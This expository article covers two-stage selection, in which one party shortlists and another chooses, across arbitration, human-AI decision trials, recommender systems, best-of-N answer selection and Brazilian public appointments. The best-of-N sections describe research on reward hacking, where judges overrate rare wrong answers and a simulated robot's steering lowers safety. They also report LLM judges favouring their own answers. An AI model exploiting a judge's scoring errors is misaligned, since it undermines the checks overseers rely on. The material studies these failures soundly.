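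In theory, the nominator should list his favourite alongside people the other side dislikes, and with these stakes that mostly worked. But in a real dispute between a union and an employer, a chooser who feels insulted may appoint somebody neither side wants, and both must then accept that arbitrator's ruling.

### What the New Jersey records add

The laboratory results matter more if real parties resemble the students, and the New Jersey arbitration cases, in which the parties used veto-rank, give some reason to think they do. Unions and employers in those cases often struck out the same names. The Opposite rankings, where honesty is a sound strategy under veto-rank, are therefore probably the least realistic of the four.

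Most of the students misstated their rankings when money was at stake, which also supports de Clippel and colleagues' view that employers who reversed their ranking of the same two arbitrators were acting strategically.

Bloom and Cavanagh (1986) had earlier reached a different conclusion using New Jersey cases from 1980. They estimated what each side wanted in an arbitrator and found, for instance, that employers liked economists more than unions did. To check whether strategic voting had distorted the estimates, they repeated the analysis with first choices only, assuming that even a strategic party ranks its real favourite first. The estimates hardly changed, which they took as evidence that the parties had ranked honestly. But in the laboratory, many students did not put their favourite first when it was the other side's worst option, since a first ranking is wasted on an option the opponent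 is sure to strike out.

No agency used shortlisting, so there are no records of how it works outside the laboratory. De Clippel and colleagues wonder whether agencies avoid it because the two sides have unequal roles. Agencies could toss a coin to decide which side draws up the shortlist, as some already do to decide which side goes first when the two take turns striking out names.

### Conformal prediction

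In the other experiments, an algorithm makes the list and a person picks the right answer from it. The designer mainly has to decide how long the list should be.

A fixed shortlist length is wasteful, because an algorithm's predictions may be nearly certain for one case and very uncertain for the next. Conformal prediction varies the length from case to case so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs a set of cases with known answers and an algorithm that scores every possible answer.

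Suppose the algorithm labels images, the designer wants the right label on the list 90% of the time, and 99 images with known labels are available.

1. For each of the 99 images, note the score that the algorithm gave to the right label.
2. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.15.
3. For a new image, list every label that scores at least 0.15.

The list has one name if the algorithm gives "dog" a score of 0.95, and three if it gives "dog" 0.40, "wolf" 0.35 and "fox" 0.20.

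The method works because the new image can be treated as the hundredth in a batch with the other 99. The score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so there is a 90% chance that it ranks in the top 90 and the label gets on the list. This requires the new image to come from the same source as the other 99. The method works even with a poor algorithm, but the lists will have to be longer to reach the same coverage.

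The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage could be 99% for cats and 60% for wolves. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it's unclear how such a guarantee relates to what decision-makers want and how they use the list. A doctor, for example, wants to know about her particular patient.

### Lists of varying length against lists of three

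*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people do better with such lists on three tasks. Participants had to name an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the feeling expressed in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

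For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the algorithm's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal list. Everyone could choose any answer. The researchers measured the coverage of the three-answer lists and set the conformal lists to match it, so that any difference would come from the length of the lists and how it varied.

| | Objects | Feelings | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
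| Algorithm's first choice is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Three-name list contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal list contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

People were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with three-name lists on all three tasks. On the feelings task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-name lists. People were also significantly more accurate with three-name lists than with no help on two tasks, but the improvement on the objects task was not significant. Neither kind of list made people consistently faster.

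On the feelings task, most of the mistakes came from the second stage. The right answer was on the conformal list 91.8% of the time, and people picked it in at most about 64% of those cases, or fewer if some of their right answers came from outside the list. When the algorithm's top three contained the answer, its first choice was right 71% of the time.

The conformal lists helped most when they had a single name. Cresswell and colleagues also tried a less efficient version on the feelings task. It had the same coverage target but longer lists, averaging 2.77 names, and accuracy dropped to 56.9%. People did about as well as before with lists of any given length, but they did worse overall because fewer lists had only one name.

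A list can also pass on the algorithm's weaknesses. The algorithm was bad at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, among other things, and people who saw its lists tended to do worse on these than people who had no help.

### Forced to stay on the list or free to leave it

In most two-stage procedures, the chooser has to pick from the shortlist. When the list comes from an algorithm that might be wrong, letting the chooser overrule it seems safer. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 images, each belonging to one of 16 categories. People saw conformal lists of every length the algorithm could produce.

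Participants in the strict version had to choose from the list, while those in the lenient version could also click "Other" and give any of the remaining labels. The strict version led to higher accuracy at every competitive setting of the coverage rate.

This is less surprising when the possible gains and losses are compared. If the list contains the right label 95% of the time, freedom to leave it can add at most five percentage points to accuracy, and only if people find the right label every time it is missing. That freedom lowers accuracy whenever someone leaves a list from which they would have picked correctly. So it helps only if people can tell the bad lists from the good ones.

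Cresswell and colleagues' participants could choose answers outside the list, and had been told how often the lists contained the right answer. With conformal lists, they chose from the list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, almost exactly matching the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. But these rates don't show whether participants chose outside the list on the occasions when it was wrong.

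The strict version needs a well-chosen coverage rate, because a list that leaves out the right answer guarantees a mistake. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated the lists with 120 images of known label, which gave them 120 possible settings to compare. Testing each setting separately on people would have taken a long time, so they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. They also assumed that someone who misses the right label on a list that contains it would have missed it on any longer list. From one answer, they could therefore infer what would have happened under many other settings.

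Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the same person can't see an image for the first time twice, but its consequence for averages held in the data. When the list contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy images. The Mallows model shows the same pattern as k grows.

Under the strict version, some people who would have been right by themselves are wrong because the list excludes their answer. Average accuracy doesn't show this harm. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) devised a way to keep such cases below a preset frequency, using only a record of the answers people give without help. Data from two studies with people showed a trade-off between this harm and accuracy. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more errors in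 total to have fewer cases in which the list excluded a doctor's correct answer.

### A list at every step of a game

Many tasks, unlike choosing a label, need a series of decisions in which each affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and the player tries to save as many as possible. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others.

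An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the scores are rescaled to run from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player may choose only the best tile and those whose scores are within a margin ε of it. A small random boost to the other tiles' scores makes the lists vary a little. With a margin of 0 the list almost always has one tile, so the agent in effect makes the choice, while a margin of 1 lets the player choose any burning tile. The list is long when many tiles look about equally urgent and short when one stands out.

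The best margin was about 0.1. With it, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, as measured by how much forest caught fire.

The players saw the same board as the agent, so they added no information that it lacked. They were apparently good at choosing between tiles that the agent rated nearly equal, and the list kept them from choosing tiles that the agent rated much lower.

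The advantage over the agent is probably a little smaller than 2.31%, because Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 margins and took the best, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. They also acknowledge that a single toy game provides little evidence about other kinds of decision.

Their method lets the designer test every margin from 0 to 1, including the extremes where the agent or the person decides everything. With enough data, the margin that does best on average can't do worse than either extreme. The same holds for any shortlist whose length the designer can set anywhere from one name to the whole pool.

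### Two suggestions from a language model

The algorithms in the image trials could only choose among fixed labels. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-5-mini, answer questions about science, long texts, factual claims and whether somebody was being deceptive. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People could also give a different answer.

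On these hard questions, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two suggestions. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. The comparison had only 122 questions, so the 0.6-point difference between people with suggestions and the model is not meaningful.

Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the model. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.213). After weighting by how often the model was right, about two thirds of the total gain came from questions that the model would have answered correctly on its own.

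In individual answers, Xu and colleagues also found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. In Donahue and colleagues' model, this kind of anchoring can make a pair perform worse than the nominator alone. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the algorithm's order, which may partly explain why their lists worked better. But the two trials also used different tasks and algorithms, and neither compared ordered lists with shuffled ones.

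A conformal list wouldn't have solved the problem on every kind of question. When Xu and colleagues tested the model on detecting deception, it was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Conformal prediction could still produce lists that contain the right answer at the specified rate, but the length of a list would be almost no help in identifying which cases need careful review.

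### When people with a list beat the algorithm

A list nearly always helped the people who used it. Whether they then did better than the algorithm alone is a harder test.

| Task | Free to leave the list? | People alone | Algorithm alone | People with the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects, 20 labels | yes | above 83.3% | 83.3% | higher than either |
| Feelings, 10 labels | yes | below 55.4% | 67.2% | 59.1% |
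| Names, 20 labels | yes | below 91.1% | 91.1% | between the two |
| Hard questions | yes | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Images, 16 labels | no | 76.0% | 84.8% | higher than either |
| Wildfire game | no | worst | middle | best |

(The first three rows give the results for conformal lists. The result for images with 16 labels is for the best strict setting, and it is Straitouri and colleagues, in their paper on the wildfire game, who count that system among those that beat both people and algorithm.)

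When people could choose options outside the list, they clearly beat the algorithm only on the objects task, where they were already better than it without help. When they had to choose from the list, they beat the algorithm on both tasks, even though they were worse than it without help.

Requiring people to choose from the list may not explain all of the better results. In the strict trials, the researchers also searched for the list length at which people did best, while Cresswell and colleagues set theirs to match the coverage of three names, and Xu and colleagues always showed two. The comparison of strict and lenient lists on the same images is better evidence, because both versions used the same lists.

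The results on the feelings task fit the theory of two stages that make independent mistakes. In that theory, a chooser much less accurate than the nominator makes the final result worse than if the nominator had decided alone. As algorithms improve, this will happen on more tasks unless the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

### From students to expert committees

An expert often has information that the algorithm lacks. A doctor has talked to the patient, and a football scout has watched the player train. In the image trials and the wildfire game, people and the algorithm had the same information, so these trials probably understate the value of letting an expert choose an option outside the shortlist. Xu and colleagues warn that their results could be very different with specialists, especially on the science questions. Their participants' majority vote was correct on 44% of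 one set of graduate-level questions, compared with 68% for the model.

Experts also get less feedback. Cresswell and colleagues told people the right answer after each of 50 or 100 questions, so they could learn how far to trust the lists. A hiring committee makes a few appointments a year and never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

Arbitration is closer to the conditions of the experiment. The lawyers who choose arbitrators often know the other side well, and they make such choices repeatedly, so the late rounds of the experiment are the better guide to their behaviour. But the students could see each other's exact rankings, while a union has to guess the employer's. A nominator who guesses wrong may shortlist someone the chooser prefers to the nominator's favourite.

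None of these experiments had a committee nominate or choose. Xu and colleagues' data come closest, because several people answered each question separately and without help. Individual answers were right 43.5% of the time and majority answers 49.9%, so pooling several choosers' answers can remove some of their errors. Committee members, however, talk to each other before they vote, and if they all start from the same ranked list, their mistakes may no longer be independent.

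## Computer experiments in which machines nominate and choose

Large websites such as YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest use two-stage selection to decide what to show each visitor. Several fast programs, which engineers call nominators, cut millions of items to a few hundred. A slower, more accurate program, the ranker, then chooses among those. The ranker can't score every item in the fraction of a second before the page loads.

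Both stages learn as they go. The system gets feedback from visitors only on the items the ranker shows, so it has to try unfamiliar items now and then. LinUCB, a standard method for this, estimates each item's value, adds a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and picks the item with the highest total. When one program makes the whole choice, LinUCB is close to the best possible method.

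Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, showed that the exploration strategy LinUCB can fail badly when both stages use it. In their example, items 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 on average. One nominator has only item 1, the other has items 2 and 3, and each puts forward one item. The ranker has run long enough to have learned the items' values, while the nominators are new.

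When the second nominator puts forward item 3, the ranker shows it, and the nominator's estimate of its value becomes more certain. When it puts forward item 2, the ranker shows item 1 instead, so the nominator gets no data about item 2. Item 2 therefore keeps its full bonus for uncertainty while item 3's bonus shrinks. The nominator ends up putting forward item 2 almost every time, and visitors see item 1. Each of these rounds loses 0.25 compared with showing item 3, so the total loss grows without limit.

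A more accurate chooser improved the result in the Mallows model, but in this example a better-trained ranker makes the result worse because it does not show the item that the nominator has to learn about. In simulations, the losses grew with the ranker's head start in training.

Hron and colleagues propose a remedy that takes three lines of code. If a nominator's estimate for the item it has just nominated is less certain than the ranker's, the nominator copies the ranker's estimate and level of certainty. With this change, a better-trained ranker improved the results. They tested the remedy only on simulated data.

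### What a nominator should learn from

In a second paper, *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021), Hron, Krauth and colleagues split the total loss into two parts. The nominators' part is the gap between the best item in the pool and the best item on the shortlist, and the ranker's part is the gap between that shortlisted item and the one the ranker shows.

Engineers can train the ranker as if it worked alone, because a ranker that performs well on every list also performs well on the nominators' lists. Nominators are harder to train. They can learn from every item the system shows or only from items in their own pool, and the paper proves that each method can fail where the other works.

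In one example from the proof, three items are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The first nominator has only item 1, and the second must choose between items 2 and 3. The second nominator uses only some of the items' features, and on those features item 1 is the exact opposite of item 3. Its model is linear, so it must give the two items opposite values. If it is trained on all three items, it values item 3 at (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375, a compromise between 1 and −0.25. It values item 2 correctly at 0.5 and nominates it, so the ranker can't choose the best item. The system gets 0.5, while picking one of the three items at random would give 0.58 on average. If the second nominator were trained only on its own two items, it would value item 3 at 1 and correctly nominate it.

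A second example shows the reverse. The nominator's own pool has two good items, worth 1 and 0.875, that look like opposites, and a poor one worth 0.17. A fourth item, outside the pool, is worth 0.75 and looks to the nominator exactly like the best one. If the nominator learns only from its own pool, the two good items pull its estimates in opposite directions, and it values them at about 0.06 and −0.06. It values the poor item correctly and so nominates it, though it is the worst of the four. If it also learns from the fourth item, it values the best one at 0.29 and nominates that instead.

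### Separate pools for separate nominators

Hron and colleagues also ran experiments on AmazonCat-13K, a collection of Amazon product reviews. The task was to name a category that fitted the product, and the smaller version had 100 categories. The ranker received 400 numerical features of each review's text, and each nominator received a random subset of them.

After 5,000 rounds, the two-stage systems had lost much less than a single program with the nominators' limited view. They also did better with more nominators. Most of the loss came from the nominators when there were few of them, and from the ranker when there were many.

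Luck explains part of this improvement. About 10% of the options were right, so ten nominators picking at random from separate pools would include at least one right option 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. Adding nominators can therefore raise coverage even if they pick no better than chance, but the ranker then has to choose from more options.

The researchers themselves first divided the categories among the nominators, then tried letting the system learn the division, so that each nominator specialised in the items it judged best. With 10 or 20 nominators, learned pools usually beat random ones on 50,000 test cases, both in the share of the top five suggestions that were right and in the share of right categories that appeared in the top five. Random pools sometimes did better when the system had only 100 training examples per category, too few to learn a good division. The researchers had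 no access to a working commercial system, so they couldn't test whether visitors would notice the difference.

Each nominator in these systems is guaranteed one place on the list. This protects a nominator with unusual items better than a vote would, but it makes the shortlist depend on how items are divided into pools. If the two best items share a pool, only one of them can reach the ranker, while a nominator with nothing good still fills a place. The designer should therefore judge a nominator by what it adds to the others' picks. A fairly weak program that finds items the rest overlook can be more useful than a second copy of the best program.

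### Coverage and choice among a language model's answers

A language model can also produce a shortlist for a single question. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and a judge picks one. The judge may be another language model, a reward model (trained to score answers) or, if the answers are computer programs, a set of tests. The N answers are a shortlist from everything the model could have written, so N is the size of the shortlist, called k so far.

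Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and writes 20 answers. The probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. That answer is right only about 49% of the time. (These figures are plain arithmetic, not a measured result.)

This is because wrong answers are so common. On average, the 20 answers include two right ones and 18 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 1.8 of each, so the choice between them is right about half the time.

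Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If the model is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then it accepts a share s = tp + f(1 − p) of all answers, and

P(submitted answer is right) = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the probability that the judge accepts anything.

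| N | Coverage | Right answer submitted, if there is one | Right answer submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling N from 20 to 40 would add less than one point. Reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts from 10% to 1% would add about 30 points. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts no wrong ones, so extra attempts can keep improving the results.

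### Measured gaps

Researchers call the difference between the second and fourth columns the generation–verification gap. It is large in practice.

| | Competition mathematics | Geometry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Iyengar | Yue and Qu |
| Problems | 128 | 441 |
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| One answer is right | 27% | 24.2% |
| Answers per problem | up to 10,000 | 16 |
| Coverage | 98% | 68.9% |
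| Selected answer is right | about 43% | 38.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the final answer was chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers. On the geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) used a vote in which a trained judge weighted each answer. Increasing the number of answers from 8 to 16 raised coverage but hardly improved the selected answers. Selection did especially badly when only one or two of the 16 answers were right, as expected of a vote.

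Coverage can overstate the model's ability, because a correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning. For each of 195 of the geometry problems, Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind one correct answer without telling it that the answer was correct. It found the reasoning sound in only 12 cases. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts, a small sample, and agreed with all of them.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A single judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random, accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, which is no real improvement. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting makes these errors more likely. The judges' mistakes overlapped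 less on a set of graduate-level science questions, where using nine verdicts instead of one led to a 4.8-point rise in the share of right answers submitted when N was 64.

Most of these answers come from small models or from models released in 2024 or earlier. Stronger models are right more often on the first attempt, so their gaps on the same problems are probably smaller.

### When more answers make the choice worse

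A longer list can reduce accuracy when the judge scores each answer and the system submits the one with the highest score, though this can't happen under Iyengar's formula.

Suppose a model's answers are right 50% of the time. The judge always ranks right answers above ordinary wrong ones, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores higher than any right answer. The submitted answer is right if the list includes a right answer and none of these rare wrong answers.

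| N | Submitted answer is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

A longer list gives the judge more chances to badly overrate an answer, and one such error is enough to make a bad answer win. Someone who tested this judge on a few hundred answers might never see such an error. Researchers call the problem reward hacking or overoptimisation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a good way of answering is at most about

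C/N + ε√N.

C is larger when the model writes good answers less often, and ε is the typical size of the judge's scoring error. The first term falls as N grows because the list becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because the judge can make very large errors on rare answers without raising its typical error much. An answer that appears on average once in N attempts can have an error as large as ε√N, and it is likely to appear in a list of N answers. The best N is therefore around (C/ε)^(2/3), and calculating it requires knowing how accurate the judge is.

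In their experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, wrote 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Four reward models then judged the answers. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to taking a single answer from Phi-3-Mini.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Highest score wins | Cautious rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
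| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest judge, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than not choosing at all. Huang and colleagues' own remedy, the cautious rule, selects at random among the high-scoring answers and limits how much any score can raise an answer's chance of winning. They prove that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows. The rule helped with the weaker judges but made little difference with the better ones, even though they report it at its best setting.

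A long list can make results worse when wrong answers are harmful, even if the judge only accepts or rejects. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, and then ran stricter tests. The problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, so a program that passes late is more likely to have a hidden fault. When the harm from a faulty program was at least as great as the benefit of a working one, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, and for some weak models it was zero.

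The same problem can affect robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot generate up to 75 possible movements at each step. A second simulation predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to these predictions so they could compare each score with the correct one.

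Over all 60 tasks, going from one movement to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 49.8%. More choice therefore helped on average, but it hurt on some tasks. In one group of tasks that tested human safety, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 movements to 70% with 75. (The researchers picked out this group because it shows the problem clearly, and it has only 50 trials at each length.)

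A safety filter wouldn't have solved this. With one kind of error, Khattar and colleagues removed every movement that the judge predicted to be unsafe and let it choose among the rest. As the list grew from five movements to 75, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. The judge had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so the filter didn't remove them. Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements raised safe completion by about four points for two kinds of error and about one point for the third.

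### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also prefer its own answers or those of related models. Those answers may be better, so high scores for them don't prove bias. Researchers therefore compare the judge's scores with those that other judges give the same answers.

By this measure, *UDA* (2025) found effects ranging from a 38% penalty to a 90% bonus for a judge's own answers on one set of questions. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that weaker Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for other models in their family.

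Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can process images and found that every judge favoured its own output. In nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family, the judge also favoured the other Qwen model. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judges compared feedback, a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family than other judges were, while Gemma and Llama judges favoured theirs by 3.8% and 2.6%.

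Biases of a few percent matter mainly in close contests. *Play Favorites* found a self-preference about as large as a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide which of the two came first. If all N answers come from one model, an equal bonus for every answer doesn't change which one scores highest, so family bias is mostly a problem for lists drawn from several models.

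### Pools drawn from several models

Mixing models in a pool can help because one may solve problems another can't, but the gain is limited because models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B each solved 38 of the 128 mathematics problems in Iyengar's data less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two raised the share of right answers submitted by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly five points expected if their failures were independent. In a test of 175 software-repair systems, all failed to fix the same 26 of 500 known faults.

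Iyengar proves that replacing some of one model's answers with another's improves coverage only if the second model does better on the problems that the first still fails. A second model can meet this condition even if it is weaker overall, and being stronger overall does not guarantee that it will.

One model can also dominate a mixed pool by writing more answers. Suppose one model is right 40% of the time on a question and another is right 10% of the time. As before, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Iyengar's formula for several models gives these results.

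| Answers from the stronger model | Answers from the weaker model | Submitted answer is right | Submitted answer comes from the weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 85% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 75% | 29% |
| 10 | 30 | 66% | 56% |

With 30 answers, the weaker model wins more often than the stronger one, although the judge treats them alike. Limiting the number of answers per model reduces this advantage.

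A limit doesn't help against a model whose wrong answers are more persuasive. Suppose two models each write ten answers and are each right 10% of the time, but the judge accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers and 10% of the other's. Adding the more persuasive model's answers to the other's raises coverage from 65% to 88%, but lowers how often a right answer is submitted from 43% to 33%. Two thirds of the submitted answers then come from the more persuasive model.

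Stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to catch. On a standard set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna 7B, an early small model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are more often faulty when they come from weaker models. Both findings can hold because weaker models write more wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are faulty. The figure rises to about 15% for a model that is right 10% of the time, even if only 2% of its wrong programs pass.

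When the judge gives scores, the designer can correct for persuasiveness by setting a separate pass mark for each model. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes under 19 reward models. With a common pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. With pass marks set so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, this happened under only nine, which is what chance would produce. Tests that a program either passes or fails can't be adjusted this way.

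Dividing computing equally among models is a poor default. Iyengar used a simulated judge to compare several rules for dividing a fixed amount of computing among models of different sizes. On the mathematics problems, equal shares did 17 points worse than the best division. Spending everything on the strongest model did 12 points worse, partly because a small budget was too small to generate even one of its answers. A method that first tried each model on a sample of problems with known answers came within a point of the best division.

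## Evidence from public appointments

Governments fill many offices by two-stage selection, and some set both the length of the list (k) and the number of votes per nominator (v). Barberà and Coelho recorded the four rules below in 2013. The fourth column gives the share of nominators a bloc must exceed to be sure of filling the whole list, derived from the condition for shutting out a minority.

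| Office | k | v | Bloc must exceed | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecutor-general in most Brazilian states | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | List required by Brazil's constitution |
| Rector of a Brazilian federal university | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | Abolished in March 2026 |
| Member of a Chilean court of justice | 3 | 2 | 3/5 | As recorded in 2013 |
| Member of Chile's Supreme Court | 5 | 3 | 5/8 | As recorded in 2013 |

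The rule for state prosecutors-general gives a majority of nominators the most control. Each prosecutor votes for three colleagues, so any group of more than half the prosecutors can decide all three names, and the governor may have to choose among three members of one faction. Article 128 of the constitution requires the governor to pick from the list, and the 2026 law on rectors did not change that.

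The President appoints the federal prosecutor-general, and the constitution does not require him to choose from a list. Federal prosecutors have organised their own list in the past, and *Lista tríplice para PGR* (Sadek and Mantovani, 2026) calls for its return. Such an informal list limits the President only as long as he chooses to respect it.

In Chile, the Supreme Court votes on five names to fill a vacancy among its own members, and the President picks one. According to Barberà and Coelho, two thirds of the Senate must then approve the President's choice. If the Senate refuses, the Court replaces the rejected name and the President picks again. Just over a third of the senators can therefore block a candidate but not propose one. The Court gains from a refusal because it can choose the new name knowing whom the Senate won't accept.

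### Three lengths of list for Brazil's rectors

Brazil has twice shortened the list from which its President chooses the rectors of federal universities. Universities sent six names until the mid-1990s and then three. Since March 2026 they have sent only the winner of a university election.

Universities sent the president three names, but according to O Liberal's *Congresso aprova novo modelo para escolha de reitores de universidades federais; entenda*, presidents since 1998 had by tradition appointed the candidate with the most votes. In practice, this reduced the list to one name, even though the law allowed a wider choice. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019, broke with the tradition under the same law.

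Several counts exist of how often he passed over the winner.

| Who reports the count | Period | Appointments | Winner passed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brasil de Fato | to August 2019 | 12 | 6 |
| GZH | 2019 to 2021 | 50 | 18 |
| O Liberal | whole presidency | 69 | 21 |

The first row comes from Brasil de Fato, which counts "interventions" by the government. The second comes from GZH's *Lula sanciona lei que decreta fim da lista tríplice* (2026), which uses figures from Andifes, the association of heads of federal universities. Abrahão, a former rector of the University of Brasília and former president of Andifes, gives a total of 22 in *Fim da lista tríplice e autonomia nas universidades públicas* (2026). The definitions may differ slightly, since winning the campus vote is not quite the same as heading the official list.

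If Bolsonaro had picked at random from three names, he would have passed over the winner in about 46 of 69 cases, more than twice as often as he did. He may have liked many of the winners or thought that some disputes with a university weren't worth having, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

The President had real alternatives partly because each voter had only one vote, which made the winner's rivals likely to be on the list. If each voter had cast three votes, a bare majority could have listed the winner and two allies, and the President would have gained much less by passing over the winner.

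The governor of São Paulo chooses the heads of the state universities from a similar list. In 2009 Governor José Serra appointed João Grandino Rodas to lead the University of São Paulo, although Rodas had come second to Glaucius Oliva. Nobody can tell from the record whether this was a good decision, because Oliva didn't hold the post that term.

Comparing the 21 universities where Bolsonaro passed over the winner with the other 48 wouldn't solve this problem, because he may have intervened where the winner was a prominent opponent or the campus was already divided. Those universities might have had a harder few years under any rector.

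In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court confirmed that the President had to choose from the list but didn't have to take the first name. Passing over a winner was so a normal use of a rule that shares power. Those who objected, including Andifes, did not think the President should have any of that power. Abrahão argues that the universities are mature enough to decide for themselves, and that presidents had used the list to intimidate them.

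The critics won on 30 March 2026, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed Law 15.367, which requires the President to appoint the winner of the university's election. In the text that the Câmara dos Deputados (2026) passed, staff and students elect a rector and vice-rector together, a special university body certifies the result, and the President receives only the winning names. About two months earlier, the *Decreto de 22 de janeiro de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) had still made an appointment under the old law, which dated from 1968.

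The new law also lets each university set the weight each group has in the nominating vote. Academic staff used to hold 70% of the weight. Students and technical staff may therefore gain influence relative to academic staff, while the university gains influence relative to the President.

The Federal University of Bahia was the first to vote under the new rules, in May. O Tempo's *Lula nomeia reitor da UFBA e reconduz dirigente no Sul de Minas* (2026) reports that Lula appointed João Carlos Salles as its rector in August. One appointment can't show whether the reform produces better rectors. Later comparisons will also have to allow for changes in who stands. Under the old rule, someone who expected to come third might have run in the hope that the President would choose them, but candidates no longer have that reason to run.

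### Commissions that nominate American judges

In many US states, a commission reviews the applicants for a vacant judgeship and sends a shortlist to the governor, who appoints one of them. Americans call this merit selection. Johnson (2019) sets out the main dispute in *Does Merit Selection Work?*, a review of Greg Goelzhauser's book on the subject. Supporters expect commissioners with legal experience to reduce the influence of party and patronage, which should lead to better judges and open the courts to groups that have had little access. Critics reply that the politics just moves to the commission.

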